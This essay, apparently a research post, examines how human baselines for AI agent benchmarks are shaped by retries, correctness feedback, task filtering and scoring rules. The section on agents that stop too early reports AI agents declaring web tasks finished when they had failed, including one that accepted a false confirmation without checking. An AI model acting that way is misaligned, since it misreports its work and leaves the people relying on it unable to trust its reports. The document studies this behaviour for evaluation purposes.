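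| What the participant hears | Order the record player | Say whether a Wii U microphone works with the Wii |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | May buy the same product again | May give the same answer again |
| "Wrong" | Knows to look for another product | Knows the answer without looking |
| The correct answer | Can report the code without buying anything | Can repeat the answer |

Ishmam and Marino keep the answers the same in every version, so a participant who knows the correct answer can repeat it. The retry would then test only the participant's memory. To find out whether people learn from a correct answer, researchers would have to give them a new goal of the same kind. Bonatti and colleagues avoided this problem by counting only first attempts, although they showed their participant a correct method after each failure.

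### How much "wrong" gives away

Some TimeWarp goals are yes-or-no questions, such as whether two football articles were published on the same day. A participant who answers "no" and is told this is wrong can then answer "yes" without opening either article. The checker would pass the second answer because it checks only what the participant reports. For yes-or-no goals, it can take the verdict from the first sentence and ignore the explanation that follows.

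With four possible answers, "wrong" still leaves three. Suppose someone has no idea and simply guesses. If they hear "wrong" after each failure, they avoid the answers they have already tried. If they hear nothing, suppose they guess afresh each time. These are their chances of at least one success:

| Attempts | Two answers, told when wrong | Two answers, told nothing | Four answers, told when wrong | Four answers, told nothing |
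|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 25% | 25% |
| 2 | 100% | 75% | 50% | 44% |
| 3 | 100% | 88% | 75% | 58% |
| 4 | 100% | 94% | 100% | 68% |

Guessers who get no feedback can match the higher figures by giving a different answer on each attempt. But they won't know which answer was right, so if only the last attempt counts, their chance stays at 50% or 25%.

Withholding feedback does little to stop guessing when one success is enough. Participants attempt a retried TimeWarp goal seven times in total, so someone who guessed at random on a yes-or-no question each time would have a 99.2% chance of being right at least once. Most people probably don't guess this way. Someone who has read both articles but misread a date will give the same wrong answer seven times, though they would have corrected it if told once that it was wrong.

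For other goals, being told "wrong" mainly gives participants a reason to look again. A participant who counted three sound bars under 150 dollars might recheck the prices and find only two. Someone who bought the wrong record player knows not to buy it again, but they can't guess the right ten-character code, so they still have to find the right product.

Correctness feedback can also give away the answer to a trick question. One goal asks for the title of an article about India's prime minister testing positive for COVID-19, and the correct answer is that no such article exists. A participant who offers a title and is told it is wrong has good reason to suspect that there is no article.

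Ishmam and Marino give four examples of yes-or-no goals but don't say how many there were in total, so it is unclear how much higher the human success rate they report would have been if participants had been told whether they were right.

### A request to try again is also a clue

Participants can learn something about their results from which goals they are asked to retry, even if nobody tells them whether they were right. Suppose someone fails 10 of 100 goals, and the researchers ask them to retry those 10 and five that they solved. The chance that any given answer was wrong is 10% across all 100 goals, but 67% among the 15 they are asked to retry. If the researchers asked them to retry all 100, it would still be 10%.

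| Solved goals in the retry set | Chance that a retried goal was failed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100% |
| 5 | 67% |
| 10 | 50% |
| 30 | 25% |
| 90 | 10% |

TimeWarp's retry set includes some solved goals, so a request to retry does not prove that the first answer was wrong. But the request still gives participants a clue unless solved goals are as likely to be retried as failed ones. Retrying a random sample of 20 successes alongside 20 failures would help correct the bias from selective retries, and would lower the chance that the first answer to a retried goal was wrong to 50%.

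These figures assume participants know roughly how the researchers chose the retry set. Someone who expects to retry every goal learns nothing from the first few requests about whether they were right. Ishmam and Marino do not say what their participants knew about the selection.

The choice of solved goals gives participants a further clue, because the researchers retest only the ones they consider more challenging. Suppose a participant fails two easy goals and eight hard ones. If the researchers add five solved goals, all hard, the retry set has two easy goals and 13 hard ones. The participant failed both of the easy goals but only eight of the 13 hard ones (62%). A participant who notices that an easy goal is being repeated can therefore probably infer that they failed it.

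The clue is most useful for yes-or-no questions. If all 100 goals were of this kind, the participant could reverse every answer in the retry set without opening a page. The 10 failures would become successes and the five successes would become failures. The score would rise from 90 to 95 if the last attempt counts, or to 100 if one success is enough.

Researchers would reveal even more if they stopped asking for new attempts once a participant succeeded, because each new request would mean that the last answer was wrong. Ishmam and Marino avoid this by having participants attempt every retried goal on all six versions, so requests after the first give participants no further information about whether they were right.

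### What the website gives away

The original WebShop page showed shoppers a score, which Ishmam and Marino removed. The score could be partial, so a shopper could see that a purchase was wrong and roughly how close it was to being right.

The confirmation code gives participants a different clue, because the same purchase produces the same code on every version. A participant who gets different codes in the 2005 and 2025 shops has bought two different things, so if only one product fits the instruction, at least one purchase was a mistake. Matching codes show only that the participant bought the same thing twice, and it could have been the wrong product both times.

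Some goals have a natural end point. In one, the participant starts at the encyclopedia's article on technology and follows the first link in each article until a link leads to a missing page. The participant then knows that the search is over, but not whether they took the right link each time, since a wrong turn could also lead to a missing page.

A site can also give false signals, such as the misleading "Saved" messages in BreakingWeb, which a user can detect by reopening the page. In Yin and colleagues' tests, the six agents that received pages as text failed 70% of the 504 runs with such false success messages. In one run, Gemini 3.1 Pro submitted a product return, received a false confirmation, and declared the task finished without checking the order's status.

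People seem to be better than agents at checking that a change has taken effect. They solved 17 (85%) of the 20 BreakingWeb tasks they attempted that mainly required this, while the six agents solved between 20% and 41% of the tasks in that category. The gap is wide, although the samples differ because the agents attempted more of these tasks.

### Noticing one's own mistakes

If neither the researchers nor the site reveals an error, participants have to notice it themselves and avoid "correcting" answers that were already right. Suppose someone has solved 80 of 100 goals and rechecks all their answers. They notice half of their 20 mistakes and fix half of those, gaining five goals. They also doubt eight of their correct answers and change four of them to wrong ones, so they end up with 81.

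With right-or-wrong feedback, the same person knows about all 20 mistakes and leaves the correct answers alone. If they still fix half the mistakes, they gain 10 goals, for a total of 90. Feedback adds nine goals in this example, five from mistakes they would have missed and four from correct answers they would have spoiled.

There is little evidence on how often web users wrongly believe they have succeeded. The misread instructions in WebArena suggest that this happens, since someone who reports a travel distance instead of a travel time probably thinks their answer is right.

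*K-BrowseComp* (2026), a benchmark of hard search questions about Korea, gave participants a time limit and let them leave questions unanswered. On 60 questions, participants gave nine correct answers and seven wrong ones, and left 44 blank. So in at least 44 of the 51 failures (86%), they knew they had no answer to offer. Nearly half of the 16 answers they submitted were wrong, though some of these may have been guesses.

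People probably recognise failure less often in a shop, where every purchase ends with a confirmation page.

In BreakingWeb, participants could end an attempt by pressing "Evaluate" or "Abandon". On the disturbed sites, 47 of 140 first attempts failed. Some of those failures may have been abandoned, so at most 34% of the first attempts submitted for evaluation had failed. For second attempts, the share was at most 25%.

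### Agents that stop too early

The corresponding share was between 54% and 85% for the six text-based agents on the disturbed sites. The overall failure rates in the table below are calculated from the published success rates.

| Agent | All runs that failed | Runs declared finished that had failed |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 55.5% | 54% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 57.4% | 57% |
| GPT-5.4 | 64.9% | 65% |
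| GPT-5.4 mini | 84.8% | 85% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 68.4% | 55% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 71.9% | 58% |

The Gemini and GPT agents declared 99% to 100% of their runs finished, so their two columns are almost the same, and their declarations are almost no help in telling whether a run succeeded. The two Claude agents declared only about 65% of their runs finished. The runs they declared finished failed less often than their runs overall, but more than half still failed.

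An agent can declare a run finished without claiming success, so not all of these cases are false beliefs. Yin and colleagues still classify 75% of the text-based agents' failures as "belief failures", in which the agent stopped although a required change was missing. They argue that giving these agents more steps is unlikely to help, because the agents end the runs themselves. Having the agent reread the relevant page before stopping is more promising.

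The human and agent figures are not exactly comparable, because people attempted 140 tasks and the agents attempted all 519. Developers have also released stronger models since. But similar agents given a second attempt without feedback would have little reason to do anything differently after most of their failed runs.

### People who hear "wrong" and try again

Two large studies gave people feedback after every attempt. *H-ARC* (LeGris, Vong and colleagues, 2024) tested 1,729 online workers on 800 puzzles from the original ARC benchmark, in which the solver must draw the correct grid of coloured cells. Most participants received five random puzzles and had up to three attempts at each. After each attempt, they learned only whether the grid was right.

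| Puzzle set | Solved by first attempt | By second | By third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 training puzzles | 59.9% | 72.6% | 76.2% |
| 400 evaluation puzzles | 47.8% | 60.2% | 64.2% |

On the training puzzles, people solved about 32% of their first-attempt failures on the second attempt and 13% of the remaining failures on the third. On the evaluation puzzles, they solved 24% and 10%. The later attempts were less successful partly because people had already solved the easier puzzles.

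Ruling out wrong answers explains almost none of this improvement. The correct grid in an evaluation puzzle has 235 cells on average, so being told that an answer is wrong excludes only one of a vast number of possible grids. People must have found a careless mistake or thought of a different rule. Many wrong answers were already close. About 70% had the right dimensions, and in those grids roughly a fifth of the cells were wrong on average.

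Some participants did not use the feedback. The first 340 could submit the same grid again, and about 8% of their wrong second and third answers repeated an earlier one. Participants who did this knew the answer was wrong, so they may have clicked by mistake or given up on the puzzle. LeGris and colleagues blocked repeated submissions for later participants.

The extra attempts mattered much less for showing that the puzzles can be solved. In each set, 98.8% of the puzzles were solved by at least one person within three attempts. On the first attempt, the figures were 96.8% for the training puzzles and 95.8% for the evaluation puzzles. About ten people tried each puzzle, so someone usually solved it without first being told that an answer was wrong.

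LeGris and colleagues also compared people with two AI systems from 2024. A second attempt raised the human success rate by 21% to 26% relative to the first, and the systems' rates by 7% and 9%. The researchers conclude that people are better at learning from minimal feedback. That may be true, but one of the systems chose its answers by a vote among thousands of programs it had written, so its second answer was the runner-up in that vote, not a response to being told the first was wrong.

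### Feedback on web searches

*TEC* (Zhang, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) studied repeated attempts on the open web. Its 46 participants, mostly university students, searched for answers to 58 factual questions that an earlier AI system had failed to answer correctly. Participants had to mark at least one piece of supporting evidence for each answer. If the answer was wrong, they watched a replay of their browsing, recorded what had gone wrong, and planned what to change before trying again. They could give up after five failures.

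When asked who first sang "Smoke Gets in Your Eyes", one participant answered Gertrude Niesen, who made an early recording. After being told this was wrong, the participant realised they had misinterpreted the question, searched further, and found Tamara Drasin, who sang it in the original 1933 Broadway show.

People answered 56.6% of the questions correctly on the first attempt and 88.9% within five, recovering from 74.5% of their first-attempt failures. If their chance of success had stayed at 56.6%, they would have answered 98.5% correctly within five attempts, so the questions they failed at first were harder for them than the rest.

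The replay and the written plan gave participants more than right-or-wrong feedback, and participants might have recovered less often without these two aids. Zhang and colleagues found that people's searches moved further from the wording and meaning of the original question with each attempt, which suggests they were changing their approach and not just retyping the query.

Some participants used the feedback to satisfy the checker. When they blamed a failure on the format of their answer, they planned to correct the format 57% of the time. These participants may have already known the answer. The improvement is real if the question requires a particular format, but if the checker is too strict, feedback only helps people work around it.

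The best agent in the study matched people on the first try, at 58.6%, but reached only 79.3% within five attempts, recovering from half of its first-attempt failures. Zhang and colleagues tested only GPT-4o mini and Qwen3-8B, both small, old models, so these results are weak evidence about current agents.

Neither study included a group that received no feedback, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from being told an attempt was wrong and how much from having another attempt. Both also stopped as soon as a participant succeeded, so their later figures count success on any attempt up to that point. TEC's 88.9% is not directly comparable with TimeWarp's 97.1%, because TimeWarp's participants received no feedback and TimeWarp does not explain how their attempts were combined.

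TEC may still help show how often people are wrong without realising it. Its participants rated their confidence in every answer, and the data are public, so other researchers could count how many of the 3,214 failed attempts (out of 5,370) came with high confidence ratings. But participants knew they would probably get another try, so they may have submitted answers they would otherwise have checked.

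### Can AI models correct themselves without feedback?

Unlike the human studies, research on language models includes direct comparisons. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, had models answer a question, then review their answer and answer again, for up to two rounds. In one condition, the researchers used the answer key to stop the process as soon as the model was right. In the other, the models decided for themselves whether to keep an answer.

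| Model and test | First answer | After review, stopped when right | After two rounds, no answer key |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, school mathematics | 75.9% | 84.3% | 74.7% |
| GPT-3.5, common-sense questions | 75.8% | 89.7% | 41.8% |
| GPT-4, school mathematics | 95.5% | 97.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4, common-sense questions | 82.0% | 85.5% | 80.0% |

Every score rose when the answer key was used. Without the key, the models changed more right answers to wrong ones than wrong answers to right ones, so their scores all fell. The key prevented changes to answers that were already right, much as feedback does for the person who would otherwise have changed four right answers to wrong ones.

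Some of the improvement with the answer key may have required no reasoning. The common-sense questions have five possible answers. If GPT-3.5 had guessed at random among the remaining answers after each failure, it would have fixed half of its mistakes in two rounds and reached 87.9%, compared with the 89.7% it actually reached.

Without the answer key, GPT-3.5's score on the same questions fell from 75.8% to 38.1% after one round. Huang and colleagues suggest that the request for a review pushed the model towards a different answer. A request to retry gives people a similar clue. When the researchers told GPT-4 Turbo that its answer "could be either correct or incorrect", its score fell only from 84.0% to 81.5%. With the same wording, Llama 2's score still fell from 64.0% to 37.5%.

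These models are now very old, and the problem has narrowed but not disappeared. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on agents for long tasks, still describes self-correction without outside feedback as unreliable, although some papers report success under specific conditions. It also describes a comparison in which GPT-3.5 fixed 26.8% of its own errors while a much more accurate model fixed 16.7%. One likely reason is that the better model made fewer easy mistakes, so its remaining errors were harder to fix.

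Agents can also test their work by running programs or inspecting files, which gives them evidence that a model rereading its own answer does not have. *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (2026) examined ten agents that work through text commands and found that they checked their results in 99.5% of cases. When a check indicated an error, it was correct 92.7% of the time, but the checks also passed many wrong results. The agents repaired only about half of the errors they correctly detected (range 24% to 76%). Telling them about the errors they missed would therefore help, but they would probably fail to fix many of those too.

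An agent may also learn from an error it has already fixed. *When to Intervene?* (2026) found that after an agent had recovered from one error, it recovered from 76.0% of later errors of the same type in the same task, but only 47.5% of errors of a different type. Agents recovered from an average of 71.9% of their errors in successful runs and 37.8% in unsuccessful ones. Recovering from only some of the errors made little difference to whether the agent completed the task, just as an order with three mistakes is still wrong after two are fixed.

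### Reasons to give feedback

Withholding feedback makes sense if the aim is to measure what people achieve unaided. But people at work often find out that they were wrong, for example when a colleague writes back to ask for the travel time instead of the distance, or a customer complains about the wrong product. A baseline without feedback doesn't measure how well people respond to such corrections, which may be an important part of doing the job well.

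Feedback can also let researchers tell careless mistakes from real difficulties. If someone is told they were wrong, immediately rereads the instruction and succeeds, they could use the website all along. If they still fail after several attempts, the goal may be too hard for them, or the checker may be faulty. Participants who are confident in a rejected answer can also say so, and the researchers can then check the answer key for an error.

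Real feedback is usually slower and less reliable than a message from a researcher. Someone who orders the wrong record player may not find out until it arrives, and someone who miscounts sound bars may never find out. Immediate feedback after every attempt therefore makes mistakes easier to correct in a benchmark than in many real tasks.

Researchers can limit the advantage from elimination by leaving out yes-or-no goals or by asking for evidence, as Zhang and colleagues do. They could also replace a yes-or-no question with one that requires more information, such as asking for the publication dates of two articles rather than whether they came out on the same day. A participant told that their answer was wrong would then have to open the articles again.

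No web benchmark seems to have compared human baselines with and without correctness feedback, although the literature is large and one may exist. Researchers could test this fairly simply by letting everyone make a first attempt, then telling a random half of the participants which answers were wrong. Both groups would repeat every goal, so that a request to retry wouldn't reveal whether an answer was wrong.

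A study comparing participants with and without correctness feedback would need more people than most web baselines have had. Suppose participants recover from 50% of their failures without feedback and 70% with it. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, researchers would need about 93 failed goals in each group. If each person failed ten goals, that would take about ten people per group, and somewhat more if some people recover much more easily than others.

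## Who decides which tasks are hard, and how does that shape the baseline?

TimeWarp's retry set combined the goals people had failed with solved goals that Ishmam and Marino judged more challenging. Benchmark designers make a similar judgment earlier, when they choose which tasks to include. Both choices can raise or lower the human success rate even if people's abilities stay the same.

Researchers can also judge difficulty by participants' ratings, the number of steps, first-attempt failures or agents' failures. These measures often disagree.

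### Opinions, ratings and steps

Designers know where the answer is, so they can easily misjudge how hard it is to find. In *ComponentBench*, which tests single controls such as sliders and date pickers, a language model, GPT-5.2 Pro, wrote 30 tasks for each type of control and labelled their difficulty in advance. The labels predicted agents' results fairly well, with average success falling from 87.3% in the easiest of four tiers to 65.2% in the hardest. Human success rates can't confirm the labels, because the benchmark has a successful human recording for every task.

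A label written before the page is finished may also be wrong. For example, a button that sounded easy to click may turn out to be tiny. The ComponentBench researchers therefore replayed the human recordings and measured 24 features of the pages and tasks, such as the size of each target and the space around it.

Bonatti and colleagues relied on their one participant to count the steps in each Windows task and then rate its difficulty as 1 (easy), 2 (medium) or 3 (hard).

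| Kind of task | Average steps | Success rate | Average rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spreadsheets | 15.3 | 83.3% | 2.0 |
| Small utilities | 11.7 | 91.7% | 1.3 |
| Text documents | 8.3 | 66.7% | 1.9 |
| VLC media player | 6.6 | 42.8% | 2.4 |
| Windows system | 6.3 | 83.3% | 1.6 |
| Web browsing | 5.5 | 76.7% | 1.9 |
| VS Code (a program editor) | 4.5 | 68.4% | 2.1 |

The participant did best on the utilities, which had the second-highest number of steps. Spreadsheets had the most steps and tied for the second-highest success rate. Across all 154 tasks, the rank correlation between steps and success was only −0.11. A rank correlation runs from −1 to 1 and shows whether tasks that rank high on one measure also rank high on another. Among the 12 utility tasks it was 0.35, meaning longer tasks tended to go better, but the participant failed only one of them, so that figure depends entirely on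 which one.

A long spreadsheet task may have many obvious steps, whereas removing the cone icon from VLC's splash screen takes only a few clicks for someone who knows where the setting is. Some VLC tasks also look deliberately impossible, such as adjusting a video's brightness to match the lighting in the room, and recognising that takes knowledge but hardly any steps.

How Bonatti and colleagues counted steps may also hide part of the relationship. Counts for failed tasks come from the repeat attempt, after the person had been shown what to do, while counts for solved tasks can include mistaken steps.

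Difficulty ratings correlated much more strongly with success (−0.77). But someone who has just failed a task and watched the solution will probably call it hard, so the rating partly reflects the result. Ratings also seem to reflect effort. The participant rated spreadsheet tasks slightly harder than average despite solving most of them, and those ratings rose with the number of steps (a correlation of 0.64, compared with 0.23 across all tasks). Researchers choosing which solved goals to retry would learn more from ratings that participants give before they learn their results.

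### Tasks that are hard only for agents

Agents' failures are a poor guide to what people find hard. In ComponentBench, resizing a table column took people 1.7 steps on average, but agents succeeded only 24.4% of the time. Agents succeeded twice as often (48.9%) at entering a range of dates and times, which took people 10.5 steps. Nine types of control needed no more than two human steps but had agent success rates below 60%. With sliders, agents usually found the right one but could not drag it to the right value.

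If researchers used these failures to choose which goals people retry, they would pick many that people finish in seconds. Their choice would also go out of date quickly. In March 2026, the best AI systems scored below 1% on ARC-AGI-3, the series of interactive games without instructions. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* has since reported scores of 62.7% with the standard set-up and 99.9% with a set-up that preserves the model's reasoning between requests.

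Agents' failures are more useful for finding where agents need to improve. The ComponentBench researchers used them to design a second set of 912 new tasks, leaving out the kinds of control that agents had mostly mastered. Gemini 3 Flash, working from screenshots, succeeded on 60.9% of these tasks, down from 85.4% on the first set. People also needed more steps, averaging 5.2 instead of 2.7. The gap between people and agents on such a set is wide partly because the researchers looked for tasks that would widen it, so it doesn't represent the gap on ordinary web pages.

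### A hard goal or a hard version?

First-attempt failures measure difficulty more directly than opinions or step counts because they come from people doing the actual tasks. But a first attempt in TimeWarp covers only one randomly chosen version, so a failure may be due to the goal or to the version.

Suppose ten people try each of three encyclopedia goals on each of three versions, and nobody tries the same goal twice. Thirty people could do this with three attempts each. In this invented example, the table shows how many of the ten succeed:

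| Goal | Oldest version | Middle version | Newest version | All attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find a difference in population | 4 | 9 | 10 | 23 of 30 (77%) |
| List every animal in two sections | 3 | 4 | 4 | 11 of 30 (37%) |
| Find the year a city was founded | 9 | 10 | 9 | 28 of 30 (93%) |
| All goals | 16 of 30 (53%) | 23 of 30 (77%) | 23 of 30 (77%) | 62 of 90 (69%) |

The population goal is hard only on the oldest version, while the animal goal is hard on every version. If a single participant gets the population goal on the oldest version and the animal goal on the newest, they have about a 60% chance of failing each one, and two failures would look identical.

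Having the participant retry the failed goals on all six versions helps, but if they fail every time, the goal may be hard for everyone, or this person may have misunderstood it. Only results from other people can show which explanation is right.

A common way to model this treats the person, the goal and the version as three separate influences on *p*, the chance of success:

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = person's ability − goal's difficulty − version's difficulty

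Any of the three terms could explain a single failed attempt, but researchers can estimate all three with many people and a balanced design. This formula assumes that an awkward version makes every goal harder by the same amount, but in the table, the oldest version's low total comes almost entirely from the population goal. To capture that, researchers must add a term for each combination of goal and version, which requires several people per combination. Even ten people give only a rough estimate. If the true success rate is 70%, five or fewer will succeed about 15% of the time.

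*Investigating Human–AI Discrepancies via Multiple-Solution Problems* (2026) shows that such a design is practical with online participants. The researchers made variants of puzzles and arranged them in 50 blocks, and each of 417 people did one variant from every block. With that many people, one person's carelessness has little effect on a variant's success rate, and researchers can measure differences between variants separately from differences between blocks.

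### Two solvers out of ten

Designers can also use human results to decide which tasks enter a benchmark. In *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the ARC Prize Foundation describes testing candidate games on members of the public at a centre in San Francisco. Participants received $115 to $140 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for each game they solved. A game could enter the benchmark only if at least two of ten participants solved it completely, which the foundation called its "easy for humans" bar. Many games had six or more solvers.

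Games that did not meet the bar went back to their developers, who watched recordings to see where players got stuck. The foundation tested 414 candidates and included 135 in the final sets. Some of the other 279 may have been dropped for reasons other than difficulty, such as similarity to another game.

An invented example shows how much this kind of filter can change a success rate. Suppose designers build 100 games, 25 at each of four difficulty levels, and keep only those that at least two of ten people solve.

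| Chance that a person solves the game | Games built | Games kept, on average |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 25 | 7 |
| 30% | 25 | 21 |
| 60% | 25 | 25 |
| 90% | 25 | 25 |
| All | 100 | 78 |

Before the filter, people solve an average of 47.5% of the games they try. On the games that remain, a new group of players would solve about 57%. The original testers would score about 59% on those same games, because a very hard game passes the filter only when its testers happen to do well. Since every remaining game has at least two solvers, the any-success rate is 100%.

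ARC Prize (2026) launched the benchmark with the claim that "Humans score 100%". This figure follows from the filter and does not mean that a typical person completes every game. *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)*, a forum post, objects to the same figure for the previous benchmark, which had a similar two-person rule. A partial solution could count there, and the writer knew of nobody who had scored 100% on the 120 puzzles used to rank AI systems.

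The average person's success rate on ARC-AGI-3 is hard to work out. Ten people on each of 414 games would make 4,140 attempts, but the foundation recorded 2,893, or about seven per game. This may be because it counted a session as an attempt only if the player took more than 30 actions and finished in under 30 minutes. It also excluded people who rushed through games with little effort. If the count leaves out players who gave up almost immediately, the games look easier than they would with those players included.

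Many of the recorded failures also seem to come from people giving up. Half of the unsuccessful attempts lasted less than 5.9 minutes, although players had 20 minutes before anyone prompted them to stop. Some players might have solved the game had they kept going, so this filter measures patience as well as ability.

### Whose action count becomes the baseline?

ARC-AGI-3 scores AI systems on how many actions they need compared with people. ARC Prize counts only each person's first run at a game because, according to its *ARC-AGI-3 Preview 30-Day Learnings*, it wants to measure how efficiently people learn, not what they remember. During the preview, it couldn't be sure that online players were new to a game, since some might have played before logging in. It therefore planned a controlled study for the final baseline. Players in that study had one attempt per game but could restart the current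 level at any time, so a first run can still include several tries at a level.

For each level, the foundation ranks the people who completed it by number of actions and uses the middle person's count as the baseline. If two people are in the middle, it uses the higher count, which it calls the upper median. If five people complete a level in 18, 22, 30, 41 and 60 actions, for example, the baseline is 30.

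Until April 14, 2026, the baseline was the action count of the second-best player, who used 22 actions in this example, according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Toolkit Changelog* (2026). ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the change reduces the effect of luck and of unusually efficient runs. It can change scores substantially because the score for a level is the square of the ratio of the human count to the AI system's count. A system that needed 44 actions would have scored 25% under the old rule and scores 46% under the new one.

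Because people who failed a level have no place in the ranking, the rule is stricter on hard levels than on easy ones:

| People who completed the level, out of ten | Whose count is the baseline |
|---|---|
| 10 | 6th best |
| 7 | 4th best |
| 4 or 5 | 3rd best |
| 2 | 2nd best |

The baseline is close to a typical player on a level that everyone completes, but it is the second-best of the ten players on a level that only two complete, as it was under the old rule. Later levels tend to be harder and count for more in the final score. In *momom2's Shortform*, momom2 similarly objects that the baseline may be close to the best possible play in one game and far from it in another.

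### A program decides what is solvable

In *SCOPER*, Wei, Fang and colleagues (2026) used a program instead of people to filter their tasks. SCOPER has 870 household tasks in simulated homes, such as finding and washing dirty dishes. The person or AI system chooses actions like "go to the sink" or "pick up", sees the resulting images, and has to notice whether each action worked. In one mode they name the object they want, and in the other they point to it in an image.

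Wei and colleagues ran a "teacher" program with access to the simulation's hidden state on every candidate task and kept only the tasks it completed in both modes. This proves that each remaining task has a solution, but not that a person could find it, because the teacher can read which dishes are dirty from the hidden state.

Each task was then attempted by two of ten people who had not helped design the tasks, one in each mode. They succeeded 95.4% of the time when naming objects and 95.6% when pointing, failing in 78 of 1,740 attempts. Wei and colleagues traced none of these failures to an ambiguous instruction or a wrong success condition, so they did not revise or remove any task.

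Unlike ARC-AGI-3's filter, this filter did not use human results, so it did not favour tasks that people find easy. This also meant that a lucky attempt could not both keep a task in the benchmark and raise the human success rate. The limit on actions probably lowered that rate. People ran out of actions in 63 of the 78 failures, and some of those attempts would probably have succeeded with a larger limit. In the other 15, people stopped too early.

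Checking the failures can reveal tasks that reject correct work. To find tasks that accept incorrect work, researchers would also have to inspect some of the 1,662 successes. It would also help to know how many tasks both people failed. If the failures had fallen at random, both would have failed about two of the same tasks. A much higher number would suggest that a few tasks are especially hard or have a fault that the inspection missed.

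### When everyone succeeds

Human success rates cannot rank tasks by difficulty if nobody fails. The ComponentBench researchers asked two more people to repeat 278 of the tasks that their original annotator had done, and all three people solved all 278. This was partly because each person did every task twice and needed to succeed only once. The researchers kept the shorter successful recording. They had also repaired broken tasks during the original recordings.

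Step counts still differ somewhat. The three people averaged 2.92, 2.90 and 3.14 steps, and any two of them used the same number on 71% to 84% of the tasks. Their counts were also strongly correlated (0.79 to 0.94). So people agree quite well on which of these tasks are long, though Bonatti and colleagues' results are a reason not to assume that long tasks are hard.

*RoTA-Bench* (2026), a test of spatial reasoning in which people choose a series of rotations, shows the same ceiling effect. Twenty students did 20 tasks each, so each of the 100 tasks was attempted four times. All 400 attempts succeeded. Completion times could still separate the tasks by difficulty, but here the task order makes them hard to interpret. The students had no practice, and each did a block of consecutive tasks in a fixed order. If the blocks always started at the same points, only beginners did the first task in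 each block, and it would look harder than it is.

### What does a filter remove?

The best argument for filtering is that it removes broken tasks. When every task in a benchmark has a known solution, which is not the case in WebArena, an agent's failure is much more likely to be the agent's fault. Human testing also reveals problems that a program given the rules would not detect. ARC-AGI-3's developers, for example, used recordings from human testing to find unclear rules and sudden jumps in difficulty.

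But the two-out-of-ten rule also removes tasks that work well. If one person in ten solves a game, it is solvable, and the other nine may just have found it hard. Much real work is like this, so the success rate on the remaining tasks overestimates how well people would do on an unfiltered set. The filter also favours people over AI systems, because it ensures that people score above zero on every game in the final benchmark but doesn't ensure this for AI systems. It removes games that almost no person can solve, even if an AI system could solve them easily, and keeps games that no AI system can solve.

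Weighting cannot correct for tasks that a filter has removed. The weights for BreakingWeb's human sample work because people tried some tasks at every difficulty level. Filtered-out tasks have no chance of appearing in the baseline, so the remaining tasks can't represent them.

Researchers can also filter the participants. In the study with 50 blocks of puzzles, they recruited 497 people and kept the 417 who solved at least 40 puzzles overall and at least two in each of five groups. The reported success rate of 92.3% therefore leaves out anyone who tried hard but missed either threshold. This rule helps exclude people who click at random, but ARC Prize's approach of looking for low effort is safer because people can try and still fail.

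I would filter out broken tasks but not hard ones, at least when the aim is to report how often people succeed. Designers who need both filters can publish the success rate before filtering and the reason for each removal. They can then measure the final human baseline with new participants, whose results did not influence which tasks stayed.

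## When can an agent's score be compared with a human baseline?

An agent's score and a human baseline are comparable if researchers measured both under the same conditions, or if the remaining differences are too small to change the conclusion. The conditions to check are the tasks, their versions, the number of attempts, the scoring rule, memory between attempts, correctness feedback, time and step limits, the interface, and the checker. In TimeWarp, Ishmam and Marino matched only some of these:

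| Condition | People | Best agent |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Probably the 103 test goals | The test goals |
| Versions | One for most goals, all six for the retry set | All six |
| Attempts at each goal | One, or seven if retried | 18, three on each version |
| Scoring rule | Not stated | Average of three runs |
| Memory between attempts | Yes | No |
| Correctness feedback | None | None |
| Limit | None stated | 30 steps |
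| Interface | The page as displayed | A text outline of the page |
| Checker | Not stated | Fixed rules, with a language model for two goals |

Some differences favour people and others favour the agent. Unlike people, the agent carried nothing over between attempts, and its text outline leaves out product pictures, which some shop goals depend on. But it had already trained on successful runs through 128 other goals on all six versions.

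In TimeWarp, the score of the GPT-5 agent that produced the training examples is not comparable with the human baseline. Ishmam and Marino gave the agent the correct answer and a plan that a person had edited, so it only had to find a route to that answer. With this help, it succeeded in 98.6% of its attempts, compared with 97.1% for people. In a small trial without the human edits, it succeeded 60% to 70% of the time.

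### Could retries explain the gap in TimeWarp?

The best agent that worked without such help succeeded 37.7% of the time, 59 percentage points below people. If the human baseline counted a goal as solved when any attempt succeeded, the comparable figure for the agent would be the share of goals it solves at least once. If each attempt had a 37.7% chance of success on every goal, the agent would solve about 96% of goals at least once in seven attempts, almost the same as people.

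Real agents gain much less from retries, as Bjarnason and colleagues found, because they tend to fail the same goals repeatedly. TimeWarp's flip rate, the share of goals that an agent solves on some versions but not others, allows a rough estimate for its own agent. The rate is 63.8% after training, so if it is a share of all the test goals, the agent solved at least 63.8% of them on some version. If solving a goal on any version counted as success, the agent would be at most 33 points behind people.

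The other like-for-like comparison is between people's first-attempt success rate, which is unpublished, and the agent's average. The two would be equal only if people's rate were as low as 37.7%. In the original WebShop, the average worker's success rate was 50%, so people are very probably better than this agent, but their lead could be much smaller than 59 points.

The comparison also provides little evidence about stronger agents. Ishmam and Marino tested only open models with at most 12 billion parameters, because they wanted to train some of them.

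### Equal averages can hide different failures

Ishmam and Marino report flip rates for the same agent before and after training:

| Measure | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| Average success rate | 20.4% | 37.7% |
| Difference between best and worst version | 4.5 points | 5.8 points |
| Flip rate | 75.3% | 63.8% |
| Goals failed on the oldest version but solved on another | 45.9% | 36.2% |

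About three quarters of the untrained agent's goals had different outcomes depending on the version, although its overall success rate ranged only from 18.4% to 23.0% across all six. Training slightly widened the gap in success rate between the best and worst versions, but it made the agent more consistent on individual goals, which lowered the flip rate.

People may also have failed different goals on different versions, even though their success rates were equal. If people never failed the same goal on more than one version, the human flip rate would be 17.5%. It could be higher if Ishmam and Marino counted a success on one version as a success on all six.

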